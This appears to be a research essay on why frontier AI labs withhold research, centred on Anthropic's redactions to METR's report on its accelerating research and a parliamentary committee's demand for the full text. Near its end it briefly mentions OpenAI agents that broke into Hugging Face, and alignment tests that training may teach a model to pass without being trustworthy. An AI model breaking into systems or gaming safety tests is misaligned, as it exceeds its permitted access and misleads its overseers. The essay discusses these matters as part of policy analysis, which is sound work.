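Suppose a new training method makes its owner's progress 10 percent faster. If the leading company keeps the method secret and uses it, the frontier immediately moves 10 percent faster, because the leader's models are the frontier. Its rivals fall further behind, but dangerous AI still arrives sooner. A company in fifth place could use the same method in secret without speeding up the frontier until it caught up. The argument for withholding research to slow the field is therefore weakest for the leading company, unless that company doesn't use the method or uses its larger lead to work on safety.

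Anthropic uses its unpublished work to build models that it sells, and it was arguably the leader for much of 2026. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. A reader of its prospectus could reasonably conclude that Anthropic considers accelerating AI dangerous mainly when other companies do it.

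In a note titled *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, Matuschak had raised the underlying problem that the 2023 essay doesn't address incentives. Founders, investors and employees would all gain enormously from speeding up, so Matuschak wanted a detailed explanation of how the company would resist that pressure.

Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a team that built its research infrastructure and left in the late summer of 2026, has since described how those incentives felt from the inside. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, Zarkesh (2026) accepts that Anthropic's founders were sincere but argues that their sincerity is the source of the problem. He reasons that people who believe their company is the most likely to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier for them to compromise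 on safety to stay there.

Zarkesh thinks this belief explains how Anthropic changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing ahead as desirable. It also removed a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. The belief also gives Anthropic's staff a reason to think badly of competitors, because the more they trust OpenAI, "the harder it becomes to justify" Anthropic's "own acceleration on safety grounds".

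The letter is more about racing than publishing, but its reasoning applies to both. Someone who believes that Anthropic should lead for everyone's sake will see any leak of its methods as a danger to the public, and will sincerely call a trade secret a safety measure. This is harder to detect than a cynical excuse, because an interview would reveal only good intentions. Zarkesh admits noticing the full extent of this bias only after leaving Anthropic. This is one person's account, and Faisal (2026) reports in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* that Anthropic declined to comment on it.

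Zarkesh also gives an example of disclosure that might slow the field. In November OpenAI published its models' *perplexity losses*, which measure how well a model predicts text before its makers train it for particular tasks. Labs guard these figures because they reveal how fast their basic models are improving. But developers who want to slow down together need a shared measure of progress, and OpenAI offered one without any promise that others would do the same. Zarkesh calls it "a true olive branch", while allowing that OpenAI may have picked a measure that suits it. The acceleration argument may still justify keeping training methods secret, but it is much less convincing for figures that would help competitors agree to slow down and check that the others had done so.

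### The reply that safety research needs a frontier lab

Anthropic answers the charge of hypocrisy by saying that it can't do its safety research without building models at or near the frontier. It argued in 2023 that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and that methods such as Constitutional AI work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change as models grow. Buying access to someone else's model isn't enough, because a customer can't freely inspect its inner workings or retrain it.

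Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI. For example, whether a criminal can misuse a model depends on the safeguards its maker chose and tested. If several companies can build powerful AI anyway, it helps if at least one of them is careful. Zarkesh partly agrees and credits Anthropic with valuable alignment research and important precedents on safety and transparency.

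This is a good argument for having a strong model, but it doesn't show that Anthropic needs the strongest one or has to sell it. The company managed without selling Claude for most of 2022. The argument also has to account for the cost of frontier models. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which no charity could pay. If safety research needs frontier models, and frontier models need enough customers to cover that cost, then protecting sales becomes part of the safety plan.

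The reply may therefore justify what Anthropic does. But like Bostrom's argument about a developer's lead, it would also justify secrets that any other company would keep.

### Soares on DeepMind

Some people who accept the acceleration argument care less about why a lab keeps quiet. After GPT-4 came out, Soares, posting as So8res, praised DeepMind for drawing less attention to its capabilities work. He wrote that DeepMind had been at the forefront of hype about very advanced AI from about 2013 to 2016 but had since held back, for instance with AlphaStar, its system for playing the video game StarCraft II. He suspected that it was also leaving some research unpublished, and applauded it and other labs for that.

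Soares qualified his praise. He was sad that DeepMind had published Chinchilla, and he thought the company should stop capabilities research until people understood alignment much better. He also believed that DeepMind had probably kept a low profile on purpose and to its own disadvantage, so its motive mattered to him. But he advised people who insisted on doing capabilities research to do it somewhere that could keep it private, and that advice applies equally to an employer that cares only about profit.

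Withholding a method keeps it from everyone, whatever the motive, so by this standard DeepMind's later embargo did some good even though its motive was commercial. Motive still helps predict what a company will do next. A company that withholds research to protect sales will hide its methods but advertise its results, which attracts investment and new competitors. It will also publish when doing so helps its business, as Google did with delayed papers once it had used them in a product.

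### What MIRI's example proves about Anthropic

MIRI is close to a case of the safety motive without the commercial one. It had no customers, and it expected its nondisclosure policy to hurt its hiring and fundraising. It adopted the policy partly because it feared helping others build dangerous AI. So people can sincerely act on the acceleration argument even when they make no money from doing so. Google DeepMind's embargo is close to the opposite case, since commercial pressure seems to have been enough to produce it, with safety concerns contributing little.

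Anthropic has both a competitive motive and a safety motive for withholding research, and either could be enough, since each has been enough elsewhere. MIRI's sincerity shows that Anthropic's safety explanation is believable, but it can't show that Anthropic would publish its training methods if it stopped believing that explanation. Almost any company with $16.8 billion in quarterly revenue would keep such methods secret even without a safety reason. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed to sell shares, doesn't rank the two motives. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

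Anthropic's calls for everyone to slow down are weaker evidence of its motives than they seem, because a slowdown that binds all companies equally would preserve the leader's position. In October, Mowshowitz read the filing as saying that Anthropic would not slow down alone. But a month later, Zarkesh credited the company with delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Anthropic gives up very little by not publishing papers, but it could lose its lead as well as sales by delaying a model, so the length of that delay will be better evidence of its motives than its publication policy.

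## Anthropic's redactions to METR's report on its research speed

Anthropic let the evaluator METR study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative before the report was published. In the autumn of 2026 the company gave both a commercial and a safety reason for the redactions, saying that the evidence is commercially sensitive and that it could speed up other developers. A British parliamentary committee has since asked to see the full report in confidence. Anthropic's response should reveal more about its motives than the redactions do.

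### METR and the terms of its access

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. It started inside the Alignment Research Center and became independent in late 2023. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In 2025 it read both the full and redacted drafts of one of them, so it could see what would be withheld from the public.

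The new study was much more extensive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ran inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR employees. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

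In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) adds that METR got more access than it expected. METR saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but it did not request or receive permission to try the models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement, which let it limit the evidence that others saw. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

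Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety work, before METR had reached a conclusion. Knowing the percentage split wouldn't show a competitor how to train a model, so the acceleration argument doesn't explain the decision well. Anthropic may have found the figure hard to measure, or thought it would look bad.

METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR did not call Anthropic's redactions excessive, but for these reasons that is only weak evidence that they were reasonable.

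### Research at about twice the earlier pace

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task is one whose result can be graded, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3, and Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous.

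The public part of the case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. With different assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, the estimate could be from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

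METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. One researcher said the biggest of these was probably hiring. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster coding may not speed up research by the same amount, because researchers may still have to wait a week for a training run.

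A reader with only the index could believe that Anthropic had hardly sped up or that its pace had nearly tripled. METR settled on a doubling partly because of evidence it couldn't show. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that this hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it.

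### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A bottleneck is anything that would stop research from speeding up further, such as a shortage of chips for experiments. METR had also seen Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

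This evidence bears on whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz writes that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent this, but points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis. Readers therefore get an alarming conclusion without the material that might strengthen or weaken it. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

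Redactions don't always do this much damage. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studied the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The redactions probably mattered less there because a company can describe how it supervises its agents without explaining how it trains them, while evidence about the speed of research is largely evidence about training.

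METR's May review of Anthropic's February risk report shows why it helps to have someone else check the evidence (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued in the report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions, and had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR found these mistakes because it could examine the evidence behind the summary. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can do that for the November estimate.

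### Two versions of the August risk report

METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements about its research speed. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes Anthropic as less sure in the private version. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

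Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The latter is accurate, but readers would probably imagine a lower figure.

A doubling of research speed matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than, for example, more computing power. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report. Cotra judged from the public version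 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

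There is a reasonable defence of the public wording. Anthropic's best guess in August was below two, and it reported its best guess. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) shows that the company did not play down the change altogether, since it also said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged into its products. Even METR's later numbers leave some room. If research went twice as fast in October and AI caused 80 percent of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. (The earlier period already included some help from AI, so the comparison with no AI at all would be higher.)

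But Anthropic left out its doubt about whether it had exceeded the threshold, and neither of its stated reasons explains this well. A competitor can't build anything with the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". At most, it might learn that automating research is worthwhile, which the public version already suggested. The omission did more to spare Anthropic questions about its own threshold. Still, Anthropic may have just wanted a short summary, and it gave METR the private version, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were determined to hide the difference.

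### What Anthropic has said about its reasons

Anthropic told METR that it had redacted confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This wording doesn't specify why accelerating them would be bad, so it fits both the fear of losing customers and the acceleration argument.

The phrase also leaves out Anthropic, which METR had just found to be doing research twice as fast as before. Anthropic can still use everything it redacted.

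The acceleration argument also explains some of the redactions better than others. Details of a bottleneck could save a competitor months of work on the wrong problem. A single estimate of algorithmic progress is less useful, because competitors would learn how much Anthropic has improved but not how. Forecasts for a future model may help them time their own releases, but that is more a commercial concern than a safety one. Commercial sensitivity explains all of these redactions about equally well.

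The conclusion Anthropic allowed METR to publish may also have accelerated other developers. AP (2026) reported the doubling on the day METR announced it, giving any laboratory that had doubted the value of automating research a reason to try harder. Anthropic accepted this risk when it gave METR control of the conclusions. That suggests it cared about informing the public, although a company about to sell shares would also welcome news of rapid progress.

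Anthropic's earlier statements emphasized trade secrets more. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators may publish because findings could reveal trade secrets. The companies also feared that evaluators working inside them could take proprietary information to competitors. They discussed having employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

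The sources were anonymous, and Reuters noted that the talks had changed quickly, so this may not have been either company's final position. Still, the fear they described was of losing intellectual property. A third person, who knew of the labs' past dealings, gave Reuters an account that fits the METR case well. This person said that the information companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

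A month earlier, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". METR's terms met Amodei's standard in a narrow sense, since METR published the findings it wanted to. But an evaluator that can publish a conclusion but not the reasons for it has less independence than those words imply, because readers can't tell how carefully it reached that conclusion.

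Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had "employee-like access". Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or was "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". Much of what it later redacted from METR's report sounds like training information. So Anthropic gave a commercial reason for withholding this kind of material in October, and three weeks later it gave METR a reason that sounded more like safety.

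This doesn't prove that the second reason was an excuse. The October sentence was a brief explanation for a general audience, and Anthropic had used the acceleration argument since 2023. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, gave both reasons on X after METR published, writing that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster, and accepting that their absence made METR's work harder to check.

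### The exchange with the House of Commons committee

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, sent a letter about the redactions to Pip White, who runs Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne asked for the complete report or an explanation of each redaction, and gave Anthropic until 4 December.

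On the day of the deadline, Anthropic refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, told the committee that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and "could accelerate other AI developers". White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess", but did not say when Anthropic might change its decision.

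White put the commercial reason first, but didn't say that it mattered more. Byrne had asked White to go through the redactions one by one, and White didn't. Anthropic could have marked each passage as commercially sensitive, likely to accelerate others, or both, without revealing the contents. If it had marked some passages as likely to accelerate others but not commercially sensitive, the safety reason would have been much easier to believe. If it had marked every passage likely to accelerate others as commercially sensitive too, the committee would at least have known that nothing was redacted for safety alone.

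Byrne replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said this did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety". As of 5 December, Anthropic had not publicly answered.

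That last charge goes further than the evidence. White gave two reasons, and Byrne treated the second as though it were only a form of the first. Someone who sincerely believes the acceleration argument would also withhold the material and say that withholding it protects the public.

### Why a confidential copy matters

An outsider can infer almost nothing about Anthropic's motive from its refusal to publish the evidence, since a company would refuse whether it was protecting its competitive advantage or safety. But members of parliament don't train language models, so if they read about Anthropic's bottlenecks and keep the details confidential, this won't help competitors gain customers or other developers speed up. Neither of White's reasons therefore justifies keeping the report from the committee, unless it is likely to leak.

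A leak would be bad for Anthropic whichever motive it had, but a company worried about safety would also see a large benefit in sharing. White wrote that METR's findings were serious and that the committee was right to examine them, and cited Amodei's call for laws that would include a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. Legislators can't set a sensible limit if they don't know how fast the companies are moving or what is slowing them down. A company that mainly wanted such a law would accept some risk of a leak to help them write it, while one that mainly wanted to protect its lead would get nothing in return for the risk and might face stricter regulation.

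Anthropic has not yet refused an explicitly confidential request. White did say that Anthropic could not give the material to the committee at all, which goes beyond declining to publish it. But the committee publishes its correspondence, including these letters, on its website, so Anthropic may have assumed that anything it sent would be published too. Anthropic can no longer give that reason after Byrne's second letter.

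The risk of leaks is the best innocent reason for Anthropic to refuse again. Even METR, which handles AI companies' secrets professionally, had two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but calls both incidents near-misses. A committee of politicians and their staff is unlikely to be better protected, and a foreign intelligence service would be interested in the same document. Anthropic could also take an evaluator to court for breaking a confidentiality agreement, but would have much less power over members of parliament.

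Anthropic may have other legitimate worries. If it gives the report to one legislature, refusing the next will be harder. Mowshowitz already wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report, although he thought the redactions were acceptable if they were needed to get the study at all. Anthropic's lawyers may also object to sharing forecasts of a future model just before the company sells shares.

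Most of these worries are about giving away a copy of the report, and Anthropic could let the committee see the evidence without doing that. Members could read the report in a supervised room without taking notes, or Anthropic could brief them in private on the bottlenecks and leave out the exact figures. It could also show the report to the government's AI Security Institute, which already handles sensitive information about AI models, and let the institute tell the committee whether METR's conclusions followed from the evidence. White's letter praised Anthropic's work with the institute.

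That relationship has limits. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a top British AI safety institute. But Chris Elmore, answering for the Foreign Office on 3 December, said the AI Security Institute had strong relationships with developers including Anthropic and continued to test the most capable models before release.

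UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) records that Elmore was replying to a question about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. A pause like that is a much bigger sacrifice for Anthropic than showing a report to a committee, so it is evidence that the company acts on its safety concerns. It also makes a second refusal harder to explain. If Anthropic offers the committee a supervised reading, leaks were probably its main concern. If it rejects every form of confidential access, it most likely doesn't want legislators to examine the evidence, which is different from both motives it has given.

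## What withholding does to rivals, to safety work and to the public

The immediate effects of withholding research depend on what a company withholds, from whom and for how long, not on its motive. The British committee can't check METR's conclusions while Anthropic keeps the redacted parts of METR's report to itself, whether Anthropic wants to protect its sales or to slow down other labs. Likewise, if a lab hides a training method that saves 40 percent of the computing power, its rivals keep training without that saving.

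Motive still matters indirectly, because it influences those choices and what the company does with any lead it gains.

### How rivals learn the methods anyway

Not publishing a method closes only one of its routes to other companies. Bostrom counted the movement of staff and interns among the important ways ideas spread in AI. Someone who changes jobs may keep every document confidential and still remember which approaches failed.

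Rivals can also study a released product. In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, and so copies some of its abilities without knowing how it was built. Toner (2026), the former OpenAI board member, told a US Senate committee that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies but that several other factors matter at least as much. Some are illegitimate, such as cyber intrusions and insiders who pass on secrets. But Chinese researchers are also innovative, and Toner warned against making policy as if all their progress came from theft.

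Independent discovery can be quick. OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024 and hid its raw reasoning. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which reasons in a similar way. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the group's analyses, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. The gap of about four months between the releases doesn't measure how long secrecy delayed rivals. OpenAI had worked on o1 before announcing it, so its head start was longer. Other labs also learned from the release that the approach worked, and R1 might have come out sooner if OpenAI had published the method.

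The best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, appear to trail the best closed models by several months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favours open models, puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on METR's data on how long a task a model can complete.

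Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind frontier models at hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

Secrecy can't explain the whole gap, because the companies that make open models also have far less hardware. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers of open models, combined. If companies with so much less hardware are only four to seven months behind, hidden methods probably account for less than that. However, Epoch AI thinks its general estimate of the gap may be too low, because open models tend to do worse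 on private tests than on public ones and the leading labs don't always release their best models.

### A worked example of rediscovery

Suppose one company has a secret method and five rivals are looking for it independently, each with the same constant rate *r* of finding it per month. Their rates add up to 5*r*, so the first rival succeeds after 1/(5*r*) months on average. That is two months if *r* is 0.1, or ten months if the method is harder to find and *r* is 0.02.

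The chance that all five rivals still lack the method after *t* months is *e*^(−5*rt*). At the end of a six-month embargo like DeepMind's, that chance is about 5 percent for the easier method and 55 percent for the harder one.

The slower rivals wait much longer than the first. Any particular rival needs 1/*r* months on average, which is 10 months for the easier method and 50 for the harder one. The last of the five needs about 23 months for the easier method and 114 for the harder one. So secrecy may add little to a company's lead over its closest competitor but still limit the number of competitors for years. This holds only if every rival that finds the method also keeps it secret. If the first rival to find it publishes it, as DeepSeek did with R1, the other four get it at once.

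Real rates aren't constant or independent. Labs read the same papers and hire from the same pool, so they tend to have the same ideas at the same time. A company can also raise its rivals' rate by boasting. If all five looked harder after hearing about the 40 percent saving, and *r* rose from 0.02 to 0.04, the expected wait for the first rediscovery would fall from ten months to five.

### Secrecy in a race

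Delaying rivals could make AI development safer if it lets the leader take more care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of an AI race between *n* teams, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

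A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* now stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, the teams don't care who wins, and at 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means skill counts for much more in the race than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety the teams would choose if each did its best given what the others were doing. The answer depends on what the teams know. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

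| What the teams know | Fierce rivalry, skill matters more (*e* = 1, *μ* = 2) | Milder rivalry, skill matters less (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team in that position can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, so it has less to gain from doing so. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from races between teams of similar capability.

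If the leader is ahead by a gap *Δ* and chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by setting its own safety just below *s* − *Δ*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *Δ* to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With an enmity *e* of 1 and a lead *Δ* of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With a lead of 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40 percent.

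This supports the view that a large lead can be a safety measure. But the leader in this case cuts corners because of what the runner-up would otherwise do, so a leader's good intentions may not be enough.

But the information that raises the risk in this model is about capabilities, which companies usually advertise. A lab that hides its methods to slow the race and then publishes record benchmark scores may undo some of the benefit. In the right-hand column of the table, however, disaster is less likely when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own.

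The model simplifies by assuming that every team has the same enmity, that teams race only once, and that they can't make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggested refinements, such as uncertain information about rivals and a race that unfolds in steps. They also acknowledged that secrecy can undermine the trust teams need to reach an agreement. Labs that want to slow down together have to know how fast the others are progressing, which is why Zarkesh welcomed OpenAI's release of its perplexity losses.

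In his 2017 paper on openness, Bostrom still worries about close races but treats enmity as something that openness can change. Developers who expect to share in the benefits of advanced AI even if they lose have less reason to put speed ahead of safety. In terms of the earlier model, publishing methods could shrink both the lead *Δ* and the enmity *e*. If it halved both, *Δ*/*e* and the leader's level of safety would stay the same.

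However, Bostrom points out that a developer can stop sharing. An openness policy that the developer can reverse isn't a credible promise to share results later. OpenAI's founders planned in 2016 to be open at first and close later, so rivals who knew of the plan would have had little reason to relax.

### When publication helps defenders

The race models are about companies that build AI, but some research could also help people who want to misuse AI. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, written after the dispute over GPT-2, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examine when publishing such research helps attackers more than defenders.

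Attackers gain little from published research if they would have made the discovery themselves or lack the skill to use it. Those who gain most are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Defenders gain if they did not already know of the danger, if a good defence exists and if they can spread it easily.

Different parts of a publication also help different people. A new insight is most useful to skilled developers who had almost reached it. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could write it from the paper. A trained model helps those who can't afford the computing power to train one. A lab should therefore be most careful with the trained model if it worries about amateurs writing malware, and with the insight if it worries about competitors.

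Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software flaws with a flaw in locks. Programmers can often fix a software flaw in weeks and send the patch to users automatically, and attackers might well have found it on their own. Coordinated disclosure therefore tends to help defenders. But in 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

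Misuse of AI often resembles the lock problem. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the wider benefits of science, so a paper that harms security on balance could still be worth publishing.

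They also rejected a common excuse for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, every lab in the rediscovery example could reason that the secret would come out in two months anyway, and none would keep it that long.

Since 2020, AI has weakened part of the case for openness about software flaws. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's programmers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users. Because a published patch can now show attackers where a flaw is before most people have the update, even a field that favours disclosure may need short periods of secrecy.

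Withholding a whole model can give defenders more time. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A lag of four to seven months is not long, given how slowly open-source projects have patched the flaws that Anthropic reported to them.

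### Evidence about risk

Withholding safety evidence is harder to defend, since outsiders are especially useful for checking it. Bostrom argues that developers can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its capability, because capability gets more objective feedback. A program either passes its tests or fails them, but a model that has caused no accidents so far may be safe or just lucky. Outside critics can correct this optimism. They may also be more willing to work on safety, which benefits everyone, than on improving someone else's product.

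He also saw how these arguments could fail. If a group is unusually altruistic and careful, bringing in outsiders could make it less attentive to safety. And if safety research is already fairly open, a general move toward openness would speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Both objections are weaker when a company publishes evidence about risk but keeps its training methods private.

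Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies and evaluators need to produce much more evidence about AI risk and publish as much of it as they can. In September 2026, many people were discussing how outside evaluators could verify companies' safety claims. Cotra thought this was premature because most of the claims were too vague to confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test could mean that a model is trustworthy, or only that training taught it to do well on such tests.

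Cotra expects three benefits. First, companies would learn enough about each other's safety practices to try them on their own systems. Legal and social obstacles make it hard for competitors to exchange such details privately, so they mainly learn from public papers and reports, which usually leave out too much. Second, scientists outside the industry could help set standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have less to gain from going faster, so they might strike a different balance between speed and safety. Third, readers could judge whether an evaluator was competent or just friendly to the company that gave it access, which they can't do if it publishes only a verdict.

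Companies reply that some of this evidence is commercially sensitive, as Anthropic said of the material it removed from METR's report. The economic argument behind this is that if competitors can copy a discovery at once, its owner earns less from it and may invest less in research. Bostrom took this possibility seriously but found the evidence inconclusive, since firms also have reasons to share. Open research attracts staff, for example, and rivals need time to copy even a published idea.

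Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff make complete openness impossible. METR's report on its investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, describes the investigation's methods but omits its prompts and code. Cotra still thinks a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as its authors can.

The commercial objection to publishing is strongest for methods and weakest for results. A company can report how often its monitoring system missed a model's misbehaviour without explaining how it trained the model. But Cotra also wants competitors to be able to copy each other's safety methods, and some of these, such as ways of training a model to be honest, reveal a good deal about training in general. Copying is the purpose of publication for a company that sincerely wants safer AI everywhere, but a disadvantage for one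 that wants to protect its lead.

If only one company publishes its failures, it also takes on embarrassment and legal risk while its rivals look safer by comparison. Cotra's long-term answer is technical standards that apply to the whole industry, including internationally. Such standards would remove much of the disadvantage, but companies would first have to publish the evidence needed to develop them.

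### What the public can see

The Foundation Model Transparency Index roughly measures how much companies disclose. Of the 100 indicators in the latest edition, from December 2025, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and effects. For six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Wan and colleagues gathered the information themselves, using an AI agent and checking its findings by hand. Companies could then clarify their practices or disclose more.

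| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
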